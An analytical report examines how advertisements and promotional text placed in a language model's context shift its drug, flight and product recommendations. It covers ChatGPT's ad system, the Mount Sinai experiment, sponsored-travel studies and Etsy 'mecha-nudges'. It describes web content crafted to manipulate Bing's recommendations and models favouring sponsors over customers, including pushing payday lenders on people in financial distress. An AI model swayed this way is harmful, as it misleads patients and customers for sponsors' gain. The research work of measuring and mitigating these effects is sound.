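The Mount Sinai team placed each advertisement directly in the model's context. An advertisement displayed only on the user's screen would never enter that context. "How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance", published in the *Engineering* section of OpenAI's website on 21 October 2026, explains how ChatGPT handles advertisements. An ad stack is the set of programs that select and display advertisements. A day later, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) outlined the main steps.

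### How ChatGPT selects an advertisement

The system first turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings. The queries are probably short phrases like those people type into search engines. If someone asks for help training for a first marathon, one query might be "running shoes for beginners". OpenAI's system writes the queries and advertisers can't see them, according to Southern's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (2026). Depending on the country and the user's settings, the system may also use what the person has done elsewhere in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads*.

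An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts about similar subjects get similar lists, so a program can compare their meanings with arithmetic. A common measure is:

similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Here u · v means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the products, and |u| and |v| are the lengths of the lists when drawn as arrows. A result near 1 means the texts are closely related, and a result near 0 means they have little in common.

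In an invented example with only two numbers per text, the marathon conversation has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), an advertisement for running shoes has (0.6, 0.8), and one for garden furniture has (−0.6, 0.8). All three have length 1. The conversation's similarity to the shoe advertisement is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.96. Its similarity to the furniture advertisement is 0.

Embeddings usually contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, so comparing a conversation with every advertisement would be slow. ChatGPT's system uses approximate-neighbour indexes, which check only the most promising groups of embeddings. This is much faster but sometimes misses the closest match.

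This search finds advertisements on related subjects, whether or not they are suitable. A message about chest pain could have an embedding close to those of advertisements for a heart clinic, a heart drug and a brand of aspirin. Later steps have to remove any advertisements that break the rules.

Next, a language model with extra training for this job reads the conversation and selects candidate ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom model that works out what the user wants over several messages and runs the auctions. According to EconoTimes, an auction tool decides the placement and price, not the model. Both accounts can be true if the model starts the auction and an ordinary program calculates the result.

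The system also checks whether each candidate is eligible, relevant and likely to interest the user. Other filters apply targeting and policy rules, manage advertisers' budgets and remove duplicates.

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page, describes the auction as "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". Advertisers set a maximum bid, and OpenAI recommends starting at $3 to $5 for those who pay by the click. In a typical auction of this kind, a program multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the advertisement with the highest result wins. The winner pays just enough to match the runner-up:

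price = (runner-up's bid × runner-up's relevance) / winner's relevance

Suppose advertiser A bids $5 with a relevance of 0.4, and advertiser B bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8. Multiplying bid by relevance gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 2.4, so B wins and pays $2.50 a click. A company with a large budget can therefore bid more to improve its chances of appearing below an answer, but a more relevant competitor can still win with a lower bid.

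In a final check, the system can drop an advertisement that is inappropriate or arrives too late. ChatGPT displays the winning advertisement below its reply. A different model from the one that wrote the reply adds a neutral introduction to the advertisement.

### Can the answering model see the advertisement?

According to EconoTimes, a delay or failure in the advertising service doesn't hold up ChatGPT's reply, so ChatGPT must be able to write the reply without knowing which advertisement, if any, will appear below it. EconoTimes also reports that the advertising services, models and code are separate from those that produce replies. Its account is based on OpenAI's description of its own system, not on an independent inspection.

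OpenAI's public assurances are less specific. In May, OpenAI's Asad Awan told reporters that advertisements "do not influence the core organic model" (Axios, *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform*, 2026). "Organic" is the advertising industry's word for unpaid. In that statement, Awan denied any influence on the model but didn't explain what text the model receives.

The timing argument is weaker for follow-up questions. When a user asks a second question, the context normally includes the first question and answer. If it also included the advertisement displayed between the two questions, the model would read promotional text shortly before answering, much as in the Mount Sinai experiment. This could happen even if separate software chose the advertisement, because a program could still copy it into the conversation afterwards. EconoTimes doesn't report whether ChatGPT keeps advertisements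 out of later context. ChatGPT probably does, since OpenAI would otherwise find it hard to keep its promise that advertisements don't influence answers.

A user might also ask about the advertisement itself, such as "Is the drug in that ad right for me?" To answer usefully, the model needs to know which drug the user means. ChatGPT could give it the advertisement's text, or the model could ask the user for the drug's name. EconoTimes also doesn't report which of these happens. Asking the user would expose the model to much less sales language, though even the name alone might make it more likely to recommend the drug.

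### How outsiders could check

Researchers outside OpenAI have started to study who sees advertisements on ChatGPT's free and low-cost plans. The Brookings Institution published one large-scale analysis, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), on 26 October. Such data can reveal whether some groups get more advertisements than others, but not whether the answering model received them, because two chatbots could display identical advertisements while only one passed the text to its model.

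A different test could detect such a leak without access to OpenAI's code. Users of the free version can turn advertisements off, so researchers could set up many free accounts and choose at random which ones had them on. In each account, they would ask one question that usually attracts an advertisement, then another about which product to buy. They could use a harmless example from OpenAI's January announcement, in which ChatGPT gives recipes for a Mexican dinner party and an advertisement for a hot sauce appears underneath. If ChatGPT then recommended that hot sauce more often in accounts that had displayed the advertisement, the advertisement's text, or something derived from it, would almost certainly be reaching the model.

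An independent test with a few hundred answers could rule out an advertising effect as large as the shift in the Mount Sinai study, at least for the question tested, but not a small effect. From the study's baseline, about 240 answers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size at the usual level of statistical significance. The same chance of detecting a shift of one percentage point would require about 36,000 answers in each group.

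Asking ChatGPT which advertisement is on the screen would be quicker but less reliable. If it correctly named an unusual product that nobody had mentioned, it must have received some information about the advertisement. But it might fail to name the product only because it was instructed not to discuss advertising.

Advertisers can't easily check this either. Southern reports that OpenAI has no plans to show them which prompts their advertisements appeared with. This protects users' privacy, but it also means that a hospital or drug company would have no such record to show that its advertisement had appeared in an unsuitable conversation. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI is developing trials with DoubleVerify and IAS, two companies that check where advertisements appear. The trials concern whether a conversation is suitable for a brand, not whether the advertisement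 changes the answer.

### Which health advertisements OpenAI allows

OpenAI has relaxed its rules on health advertising since it began testing advertisements in February. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reported on 12 August that the company allowed some advertisements in both fields and had changed its rules four times since March, so a description of the policy can be out of date within weeks.

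The rules have to cover both who may advertise and where advertisements may appear. A hospital could be allowed to advertise in a conversation about moving to a new city but not in one about a lump the user has just found. So the August report that OpenAI allows some health advertisements doesn't mean they can appear below every health question.

WebMD Ignite, a health marketing business, announced in November that it would help eligible American health systems advertise in ChatGPT. Pennic (2026) reports in *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems* that the company developed the service directly with OpenAI, which had eased some restrictions on advertising by American health-care providers. WebMD Ignite plans and runs the campaigns, while OpenAI alone decides who can advertise, approves the advertisements and controls when they appear.

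The first campaign promotes heart care at a leading academic medical centre. WebMD Ignite is testing different versions of the advertisements, which areas to show them in and which kinds of conversation qualify. OpenAI bars the advertisements from sensitive personal health discussions, according to Pennic.

That wording is narrower than the rule OpenAI announced in January, which kept advertisements away from health as a topic. A question about what a cardiologist does is about health but may not count as a sensitive personal discussion. If OpenAI's policy makes the same distinction, a hospital might be able to advertise below a general question about heart disease but not below one from someone describing chest pain. This is only a possible reading, because Pennic doesn't give examples of conversations that qualify.

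The offer to hospitals also doesn't show whether OpenAI accepts advertisements for prescription drugs. A hospital promoting its heart clinic is advertising a service, and a company could reasonably allow that while refusing advertisements for medicines. Pennic mentions no drug manufacturers among the advertisers. But an advertisement for a hospital can still influence treatment, because a specialist clinic may offer procedures or medicines that a family doctor would not have suggested.

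To apply such rules, OpenAI's safeguards assess whether each conversation is suitable for advertising. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*, they aim to avoid "emotionally vulnerable, sensitive, or otherwise unsuitable" conversations. Small error rates matter at ChatGPT's size. Suppose the 230 million people who use it for health and wellness each have one unsuitable conversation a week, and the safeguards miss 1% of them. An advertisement could then appear by mistake in 2.3 million conversations a week, minus those of people who pay to avoid advertising.

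MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reported in August that advertisements were appearing with unrelated subjects, which is some evidence that ChatGPT's matching makes mistakes. However, OpenAI may be much better at recognising sensitive conversations, which is a different task from choosing relevant advertisements. It also has more reason to be cautious there, because a misplaced health advertisement could upset someone who is ill, which is worse than wasting a shoe advertiser's money.

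### Other ways for promotional text to reach a model

Keeping the advertising system separate protects the model only from advertisements that pass through that system. Other text can be just as promotional.

#### Web pages found by search

When a chatbot searches the web, the results become part of the model's context. Some are likely to be marketing, since drug manufacturers run websites for their products. These pages may lack a label like the one in the Mount Sinai experiment, and the chatbot's operator may earn nothing from them.

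Google uses the same general method for AI Overviews, the summaries it shows above ordinary search results. Pennic cites a 2026 Stanford report that found these summaries on 92% of searches about symptoms and 90% of searches about treatments. People who never open a chatbot can therefore still receive an AI answer based on web pages.

Companies are already trying to influence such answers. In August, the trade website that publishes Southern was promoting a webinar on how Freshpet, a pet-food company, got AI Overviews to cite it. WebMD Ignite's service for hospitals includes information about how visible they are in AI conversations. This is evidence that marketers see an opportunity, though a pet-food company's results may not carry over to heart drugs.

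Promotional text can reach a model through search, but the size of its effect there is hard to predict. A manufacturer's page would usually appear alongside several others, perhaps including a clinical guideline or an independent comparison of treatments. In the experiment, the model read a single advertisement with no competing evidence. Researchers could measure the effect by giving a model the same search results with and without the manufacturer's page.

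#### Pasted and uploaded documents

A user can also put promotional text into the context by photographing a leaflet in a waiting room, uploading a clinic's brochure or pasting in an article that contains a sponsored paragraph. The model then receives that text next to the question, in nearly the same arrangement as in the experiment. A program that browses the web for its user could also pass the model the advertisements on a page along with the article.

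How often this affects medical answers is unclear, so for now it is better treated as a possibility than as a known problem. People who upload a brochure know they have done so, and many will be asking the model to assess its claims. The risk is probably greater when the promotional passage is a small part of a long document and the user has not noticed it.

#### Sponsored material in other tools

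Companies that build their own products on a language model decide what goes into the model's context. A pharmacy could build a chatbot on a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic and add instructions or product descriptions that favour one manufacturer. OpenAI separates advertisements from answers in ChatGPT, but that would not prevent the pharmacy from doing this, because its chatbot would be a different product.

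ChatGPT is also gaining advertising formats in which sponsors take part in the conversation. On 16 September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let people who click on an advertisement chat with an AI agent sponsored by the business. Earlier in the year, The Next Web's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* reported that OpenAI was working on conversational advertisements with the advertising-technology companies Smartly and Criteo. Criteo's network has 17,000 advertisers.

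A sponsored agent needs information about the sponsor's products, so some promotional material almost certainly reaches the model behind it. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's promise about ChatGPT's ordinary answers, because users reach this separate agent only by clicking on an advertisement. But the new conversation may feel much like the one before it. If OpenAI allowed hospitals to sponsor agents, a patient could move from a general question about heart disease to asking a particular hospital's agent about treatment, though the hospital might well instruct its agent to book appointments and leave medical questions to its staff.

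### Which products resemble the experiment

If OpenAI's description is accurate, the experiment does not resemble ChatGPT's first answer with an ordinary advertisement below it, so the 12.7-point shift is not a good estimate of how much those advertisements change ChatGPT's recommendations. The same applies to follow-up answers if the earlier advertisement stays out of the context, which is likely but worth testing.

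Copilot also displays advertisements below its answers, but their position doesn't show what its model reads. Nor does the position of advertisements in Google's AI Mode or in OpenEvidence, the advertising-funded tool for doctors. No one can apply OpenAI's explanation to any of these products until the company behind it describes its system or lets someone test it.

Sponsored agents and chatbots that companies build to sell their own products are much closer to the experiment, because the seller can supply part of the model's context. They may have a larger effect, since a sponsor can tell its agent what to recommend, whereas the Mount Sinai advertisements only described a product.

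Web search is an intermediate case, and it also affects chatbots that carry no advertising. Claude has no advertisements, but it can search the web and read uploaded files, so a manufacturer's claims can still reach it. A patient who chooses a chatbot without advertising avoids the commercial pressure that comes with selling advertisements, but can still be exposed to marketing that the chatbot finds on the web.

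## Why do some models shift and others not?

Some models barely change their recommendations even when an advertisement is in their context. Jeannot reports that in the Mount Sinai study, all three Gemini models shifted by more than 20 percentage points towards the advertised drug. OpenAI's models shifted by 3 to 18 points. The three most advanced Claude models (Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) showed no clear effect.

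Models with "no clear effect" may still have shifted by a few points, because chance could hide a shift that small in only 33 cases. The Claude models and the OpenAI model at 3 points may therefore have behaved much alike. The range among OpenAI's models is 15 points, wider than the average shift for the whole study, so knowing which company made a model doesn't reveal much about how far an advertisement will move it. Jeannot's wording also implies that the team tested at least one less advanced Claude model, but he gives no shift for it. If that model shifted a lot, something that changed between versions would have to explain why the other three showed no clear effect.

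Newer versions have superseded all of these models. Anthropic's current range includes Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, Google has reached Gemini 4, and OpenAI has reached GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither Jeannot nor Shryock reports results for the newer versions, so the ranking is a poor guide to choosing a chatbot now.

### How a description raises a drug's score

When a model has to pick one of four drugs, its calculation in effect gives each drug a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

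P(drug A) = e^(score of A) / (sum of e^(score) for all four drugs)

Text in the context affects these scores through a process called attention, which compares each position in the text with earlier ones and carries forward information from those that match best. Suppose a patient has heart failure and the advertisement describes a drug that keeps people with that condition out of hospital. When the model answers, the patient's condition, the drug's name and the advertised benefit all match, so the drug's score can rise even if the text contains no request for a recommendation. Developers can't simply remove attention, because it also lets a chatbot use a clinical guideline that a doctor has pasted in.

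The models' written explanations fit this account. When models chose the advertised drug, their answers repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's arguments, compared with 19.4% when they did not, according to Jeannot. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who recommends a drug will mention its benefits, which the advertisement also listed.

The effect of a higher score is easiest to follow in log-odds. The log-odds of a choice are the natural logarithm of its odds:

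log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Log-odds are 0 at a probability of 50%, negative below that and positive above it. If an advertisement adds some amount to one drug's score and leaves the others unchanged, it adds the same amount to that drug's log-odds.

As an illustration, which is not the Mount Sinai team's own analysis, treat the overall result as if it came from a single choice. At 35% the log-odds are −0.62, and at 47.6% they are −0.10, so the advertisement added about 0.52. The same addition has very different effects from other starting points:

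| Baseline | With 0.52 added to the log-odds | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.3% | 1.3 points |
| 10% | 15.8% | 5.8 points |
| 35% | 47.6% | 12.6 points |
| 50% | 62.8% | 12.8 points |
| 90% | 93.8% | 3.8 points |

Advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations for unsupported supplements or clearly inferior drugs, possibly because the models rarely recommended these products without advertising. The models may also have judged those advertisements more critically.

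The table assumes that the program picks drugs in proportion to their probabilities, but at a temperature of 0 it always picks the drug with the highest score. Suppose the advertised drug scores 2.0 and its closest rival scores 2.3. Adding 0.52 to the advertised drug's score makes the program pick it every time, when before it never did. If the rival scores 3.0, the program still picks the rival every time.

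Models can be nearly this consistent in practice. Nordqvist reports that in the Mount Sinai-led study of safety reminders, all ten repeated runs gave the same category of answer in 80.4% of groups. For a model this consistent, the average shift depends heavily on how many of the 33 cases happened to be near ties.

### Possible explanations for the differences

Part of the gap between models could come from their baseline preferences. An advertisement that adds 0.81 to the log-odds of choosing a drug would move a model that chose it 40% of the time to 60%, but a model that chose it 3% of the time to only 6.5%. The first would look like a Gemini model and the second like OpenAI's least affected one, even though both were equally sensitive to the advertisement.

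The Mount Sinai team could test the baseline explanation with the answers it already has, by comparing models only on cases where their baselines were similar. Jeannot and Shryock report only the combined baseline of 35%. In the *Nature Health* study that Wanjek described, all five models leaned towards familiar brands, which suggests that models from different developers can share preferences. This is only a weak reason to doubt that baselines explain everything, because that study compared products with the same active ingredient, and models may agree less about which of four different drugs to use.

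Models may also differ in how they treat text from a source they have no reason to trust. A model that has learned to assess inserted text before relying on it should give little weight to a manufacturer's claims. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned the advertisement more often than any other model in the study and showed no clear shift, as expected if it recognised the text as advertising and discounted it. However, a model that already strongly favoured one drug could produce the same results.

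*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), an online shopping experiment, found that a "sponsored" tag made AI buyers less likely to choose a product, with estimated effects of −8.0%, −14.3% and −11.3%. The Mount Sinai advertisements were also labelled, yet most models moved towards the advertised drug. Perhaps the description of the drug outweighed the label, whereas a tag alone gives a model no reason to choose the product.

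Training is the broadest explanation, and it overlaps with the other two because models learn both their medical preferences and how to handle inserted text mainly in training. Companies also train models to reason for longer before answering, which could either expose a weak advertising claim or give the model more chances to repeat it.

Researchers could test some of these explanations by showing the models the same paragraph about a drug twice, once as an advertisement and once as an extract from a clinical guideline. If the Claude models shifted only for the guideline, they must be discounting the advertisement because of its source. If they shifted for neither, firm preferences would be the better explanation. Finding out which part of training was responsible would require further tests, such as comparing versions of one model saved before and after each stage.

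Three companies are far too few to show that business models explain why some models shifted and others didn't, and the companies differ in many other ways. The explanation seems to fit Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, and Anthropic, which keeps advertising out of Claude. But OpenAI, which sells advertising in ChatGPT, made both a model that shifted by 3 points and one that shifted by 18.

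### The ranking changes with the test

In a different experiment, Gemini was among the more resistant models. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a travel website. The website's instructions mentioned its sponsors and gently encouraged the model to favour them. The model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or one that cost about half as much. According to the marketing blog *AI Marketing Guides & Strategy*, 18 of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

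These figures are rates with the sponsor's encouragement present, not shifts from a baseline, so they can't be compared directly with the drug results. The tasks also differ, because the company running the travel website's assistant asked for the favouritism, while nobody did in the drug study. A model could be good at putting a customer ahead of its operator and still be easily swayed by a description of a medicine.

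Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the flight experiment with two older OpenAI models and ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, and the alternative, on a similar schedule, cost $500 to $700. Rates ranged from 17% to 81%. Within one Chinese model family, Qwen, the rate was 81% for Qwen3.5-9B and 29% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. This gap, like the wide range among OpenAI's models in the drug study, suggests looking for causes in individual models and versions before companies.

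The measurement in Maier and colleagues' study was unreliable. They used another language model to decide which flight each answer had recommended, and the average for the open-weight models rose from 47% to 71% when a different model judged the same answers. The Mount Sinai team avoided most of this problem in its main experiment by making models choose from four named drugs.

The customer's circumstances mattered much more than the sponsor's payment. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and a 1% commission for the website, the rate rose from 15% for a customer with $500 to 93% for one with $200,000. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by no more than 7 points. The model's recommendation apparently depended on whether the customer could afford the flight, and sponsorship could have the most effect when the customer had enough money. Drug advertisements may likewise have the most effect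 when the patient is already a plausible candidate for the drug.

### Text written to influence AI models

The drug advertisements in the Mount Sinai study were presumably written for human readers. Text designed to influence AI models could have a larger effect. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Lin and colleagues, who used known human biases in product descriptions to change how often models recommended products and how they ranked them. It also cites Nestaas and colleagues, who in 2024 manipulated web content to make Microsoft's Bing 2.5 times as likely to recommend a target camera. As the log-odds table shows, that multiple could mean a small or a large shift in percentage points, depending on how often Bing recommended the camera before.

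*CHO-Bench*, a November 2026 benchmark, uses nearly the same comparison as the Mount Sinai study, but tests the programs that choose which advertisement to display rather than a chatbot's answers. It adds short hints about a product's features, customers' needs or typical uses, and keeps the competing advertisements and everything else fixed. The hints moved the advertisement up by an average of 0.56 to 1.16 places, depending on the test. This shows that a little extra description can help a product even when the product is unchanged.

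In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) looked for signs that sellers are already adapting. In behavioural economics, a nudge influences people by changing how a choice is presented, without removing any options. A mecha-nudge does this to AI systems without making the choice materially harder for humans. For example, a seller might add "high customer satisfaction" to a listing. A shopper already reading the reviews may ignore the phrase, but it could sway an AI shopping assistant.

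The researchers used more than six million listings from Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers. They asked GPT-5-mini to select or pass on each one. Then they trained a smaller model to predict those decisions, once with the text of the listing and once without it, and compared the predictions:

information in a listing = log2 P(decision, with the text) − log2 P(decision, without the text)

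The researchers measured, in bits, how much a listing's text helped to predict a decision. They balanced the data so that half the decisions were selections, so a prediction made without the text had a 50% chance of being correct, and text that settled the decision completely would supply 1 bit. Listings from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 supplied 0.645 bits on average, which could rise by at most 0.355. Later listings supplied 0.143 bits more, about 40% of that maximum. This corresponds to a rise from about 78% to about 86% in the probability that the prediction model typically gave to the correct decision.

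Several checks make a trivial explanation less likely. The increase was still 0.117 bits after the researchers allowed for price, reviews, ratings and discounts. When they had GPT-5-mini reword old listings without changing the facts, the gain was only 0.018 bits, so sellers' use of chatbots to polish their prose probably isn't the main reason. Human participants found the newer listings about as informative as the old ones for their own decisions. The same analysis found no change in official drug descriptions from DailyMed, an American database whose texts follow standard templates.

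None of this proves that sellers set out to influence AI, because the data are observational and many other things changed on Etsy after 2022. The measure also captures how predictable the model's decision is, not how often it selects a product, so a listing that became easier to reject would also count as an increase.

The DailyMed result is mildly reassuring about official drug information, which manufacturers can't freely rewrite. But it doesn't cover their marketing websites, which they can write more freely and which a chatbot may read when it searches the web.

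### Instructions that reduce the effect

Maier and colleagues tried adding a sentence of at most 30 tokens to the customer's message. The most successful version was an instruction to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. With it, recommendations of the sponsored flight fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across the ten open-weight models, and from 53% to zero for the two OpenAI models.

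The paper's title attributes the drop to the table, but the request also included a rule for choosing. Another version, without the table, instructed the model to pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, and the rate fell to 2.4% for the open-weight models. The price rule may therefore explain most of the drop. A request for an independent travel adviser, with no rule attached, only lowered the rate to 20.1%.

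Drugs rarely come with such a simple rule. A patient could ask for a table of benefits, side effects and costs, but the model would still have to weigh them against each other, and the advertisement could affect how it does so. Jeannot suggests that doctors ask a chatbot what the alternatives are and why it prefers one of them, and be wary of a preference with no clinical justification. This is sensible advice, but an advertisement supplies the kind of clinical-sounding reasons the doctor would be asking for.

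Instructions from the company running the chatbot had less effect in the flight experiment. Telling GPT-4o to serve only the customer lowered its rate from 45% to 26%, but the website was also encouraging it to favour sponsors. The drug study had no conflicting instruction, so telling a model to disregard advertising might work better there. But it would work only for text the model can recognise as advertising, which is much harder on a manufacturer's web page than under a clear label.

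### What the safety-reminder study adds

In the safety-reminder study, which is closer in subject and also involved Omar and Nadkarni, potentially harmful choices fell from 16.6% to 10.1% across 20 models. *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the paper, describes the test. Each case included a potentially unsafe instruction, such as to proceed without a patient's consent, and a choice of two unsafe actions and two safe ones. One reminder was to "verify or escalate rather than proceed" if a choice conflicted with policy or patient safety.

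The reminder reduced harmful choices more in the group of cases where the models made them more often. In 501 variants of 50 invented templates, the rate of harmful choices fell from 10.6% to 7.2%. In the other 100 cases, which were based on real hospital discharge recommendations, it fell from 46.6% to 24.5%, which is still high.

The study provides only indirect evidence about advertising, because it contained no advertisements and the reminder warned about danger. When every drug on the list is acceptable, a model can follow a safety reminder and still choose the advertised one.

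The results also hint that a general reminder might not remove the influence itself. The team presented the cases either neutrally or with some form of social pressure, such as an order from a superior. Without the reminder, harmful choices rose from 14.3% in the neutral version to 16.0% under a superior's order. With the reminder, they rose from 8.3% to 9.6%. The order therefore added 1.3 percentage points with the reminder and 1.7 without it, and its effect in log-odds was no smaller with the reminder. If the same were true of advertising, a reminder could make a chatbot safer overall without making it any less responsive to sponsors.

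It is also unclear how far the reminder results apply to the models in the drug study. Nordqvist describes the 20 models as open-weight, while the earlier paper says they included proprietary ones. The published version may describe the models differently or cover a different set. A simple, direct test would be to give the models the 33 drug cases with an advertisement, both with and without an instruction to disregard promotional claims, and compare the shifts.

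### Training as a remedy

There is even less evidence on the effect of training. Maier and colleagues found a rate of 45% for GPT-4o in the flight experiment, while the original study's figures imply about 71%. They suggest that the simplest explanation is OpenAI's safety training between the two tests. But the name "GPT-4o" has referred to several versions of the model, and nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the comparison with only the training changed.

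Other results from the same work suggest that improvements can be narrow. When told to promote commercial study tools, GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 58 of 100 answers to maths problems it could have solved itself, while the newer GPT-4o did so in only 4. But when the sponsors were payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost, both models promoted them to people in financial distress in all 100 answers.

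The three Claude models are the best evidence that a model can read a drug advertisement and still make much the same choices. Other developers can't copy this result without knowing what caused it, but they could try training a model on pairs of cases that are identical except that one includes an advertisement, and rewarding it for choosing the same drug in both. They would have to avoid teaching it to ignore all inserted text, because a doctor might also paste in a warning about a dangerous drug interaction.

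## Does it matter if every option is acceptable?

Advertisements in the Mount Sinai study did not clearly increase recommendations for unsupported supplements or clearly inferior drugs. This is reassuring beyond the United States and New Zealand, because many countries that ban prescription drug advertising to the public still allow supplement advertising.

Jeannot writes in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* that advertising did not lead the models to recommend unproven supplements or unsuitable treatments. Shryock writes only that such recommendations did not clearly increase. This is the safer reading, because neither report gives figures and a small rise from a low baseline would be easy to miss in 33 cases.

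A small rise in bad recommendations could still matter. If an advertisement multiplied the odds of a recommendation by 1.7, roughly the overall effect in the study, a model that recommended a bad product 1% of the time would recommend it about 1.7% of the time. That is about seven more bad recommendations per 1,000 answers. In the main result, 126 answers per 1,000 moved to the advertised drug. The seven would do more harm in total if each did over 18 times as much harm as a typical switch between acceptable drugs, which is quite possible because many such switches do almost no harm.

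According to the subtitle of Mount Sinai's release, models favoured the advertised drug "even when multiple treatment options were clinically appropriate". "Even" is a little misleading, because a model is easiest to sway when it has several good options.

### The case that the shift is harmless

Guidelines often list several drugs for a condition because trials have not shown that one is better. Two good doctors can then prescribe different drugs for the same patient without either making a mistake. Hospital doctors face similar choices every day, such as whether to give a blood transfusion to a patient with borderline haemoglobin. In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) put that decision and three others with no single correct answer to six AI models. They asked each model five times in separate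 sessions to see how much its answers varied.

If a model chooses between two drugs almost at random, an advertisement that changes its choice does not leave the patient worse off, because both drugs work.

The argument is weaker when the model was matching drugs to patients. Suppose half of all patients do slightly better on drug A and half on drug B, and a model picks the better drug 80% of the time. Suppose also that an advertisement for A multiplies the odds that the model recommends A by 1.7. The model then picks the better drug for 87% of patients suited to A, but only 70% of those suited to B. Overall accuracy falls by 1.3 percentage points, to 78.7%, while A's share of recommendations rises by 8.5 points.

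So most of the shift in this example does no net medical harm, because the patients who gain nearly offset those who lose. If the model had been guessing, with 50% of patients on the better drug, the advertisement would have caused no net loss. Advertising can therefore do more harm when a model tailors its advice well.

A test that only checks whether the chosen drug is acceptable would not detect the loss.

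### Two choices in heart failure

"Acceptable" treatments can differ widely or hardly at all, as the alternatives to dapagliflozin show. Two models went from never choosing this heart failure drug to always choosing it. One alternative, empagliflozin (Jardiance), belongs to the same class, has similar side effects, and is also taken for heart failure as a 10 mg tablet once a day. Since January 2026, Medicare's negotiated prices for 30 days have been $178.50 for Farxiga, the original brand of dapagliflozin, and $197 for Jardiance. An advertisement that moved a patient from one to the other would make little difference to anyone except the manufacturers.

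Spironolactone is a very different alternative. American guidelines from 2022 recommend both spironolactone and dapagliflozin's class of drugs for heart failure in which the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. Most of these patients should eventually take both, along with two other kinds of medicine. But a doctor must decide which to start first, and which to leave out if a patient can't tolerate or afford them all.

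Spironolactone has been off patent for decades and typically costs less than $15 a month in the United States. It can raise potassium to dangerous levels, so patients need repeated blood tests. It is a poor choice for someone whose potassium is already high or whose kidneys are failing. In its main heart failure trial, about one man in ten developed breast enlargement or breast pain.

Dapagliflozin needs less monitoring and no gradual increase in dose. It often causes genital yeast infections and, in rare cases, ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Doctors generally avoid it in people with type 1 diabetes because of the risk of ketoacidosis.

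A man with high potassium should probably start with dapagliflozin, and a woman who pays for her own medicines and keeps getting yeast infections might do better on spironolactone. A model can make these distinctions only if it has the patient's details. Doctors know to include a potassium result in a question, but many patients don't, and without it the model has less information to weigh against a manufacturer's description of one of the drugs.

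The difference in price is harder to dismiss than the medical differences, because it doesn't average out across patients. Suppose, as in the earlier hypothetical calculation, that 1,000 questions to a model lead to six changed prescriptions. If each replaced spironolactone with Farxiga at Medicare's price, the extra cost would be nearly $12,000 a year, or about $12 per question. Insurers would pay much of it, so the patients might hardly notice. The extra cost would be lower if patients got generic dapagliflozin instead of Farxiga.

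An advertisement inserted into many conversations also tends to push all of them towards the same product. When doctors disagree about two equally good drugs, their individual habits spread prescriptions across both. The advertised product is usually still under patent. Generic manufacturers have little reason to advertise to patients, because a pharmacist may hand over a competitor's version of the same drug.

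### What models recommend without advertising

How much an advertisement costs patients and insurers also depends on the recommendation it replaces. Even without advertisements, models may already favour expensive products, as they did in the *Nature Health* study from Osaka Metropolitan University. According to *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (2026), a joint release by the university and JST, the Japanese agency that supported the work, the team analysed about 880,000 recommendations. The models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash and MedGemma, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4.

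Wanjek reports that the researchers wrote more than 177,000 fictional patient scenarios covering 123 disease-drug combinations. They varied the patients' demographic and economic circumstances. Each scenario named the disease and the active ingredient, so the model only had to choose a product, such as the original brand or one company's generic version.

Each ingredient had an average of 5.5 approved products. If the models had chosen among them at random, each product would have received about 18% of first choices. Instead, a single product received an average of 97.5%. The models chose original brands more often than generics, and the products they chose most often tended to rank high in Google searches and have their own Wikipedia pages.

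Some of this may come from everyday usage. People say "Tylenol" when they mean any brand of paracetamol, and a model trained on their writing may use the best-known brand name to refer to a drug in general, including its generic version. The association with online visibility also doesn't show that promotion caused the models' preferences, because an old, widely used drug will have a Wikipedia page whether or not its manufacturer advertises it.

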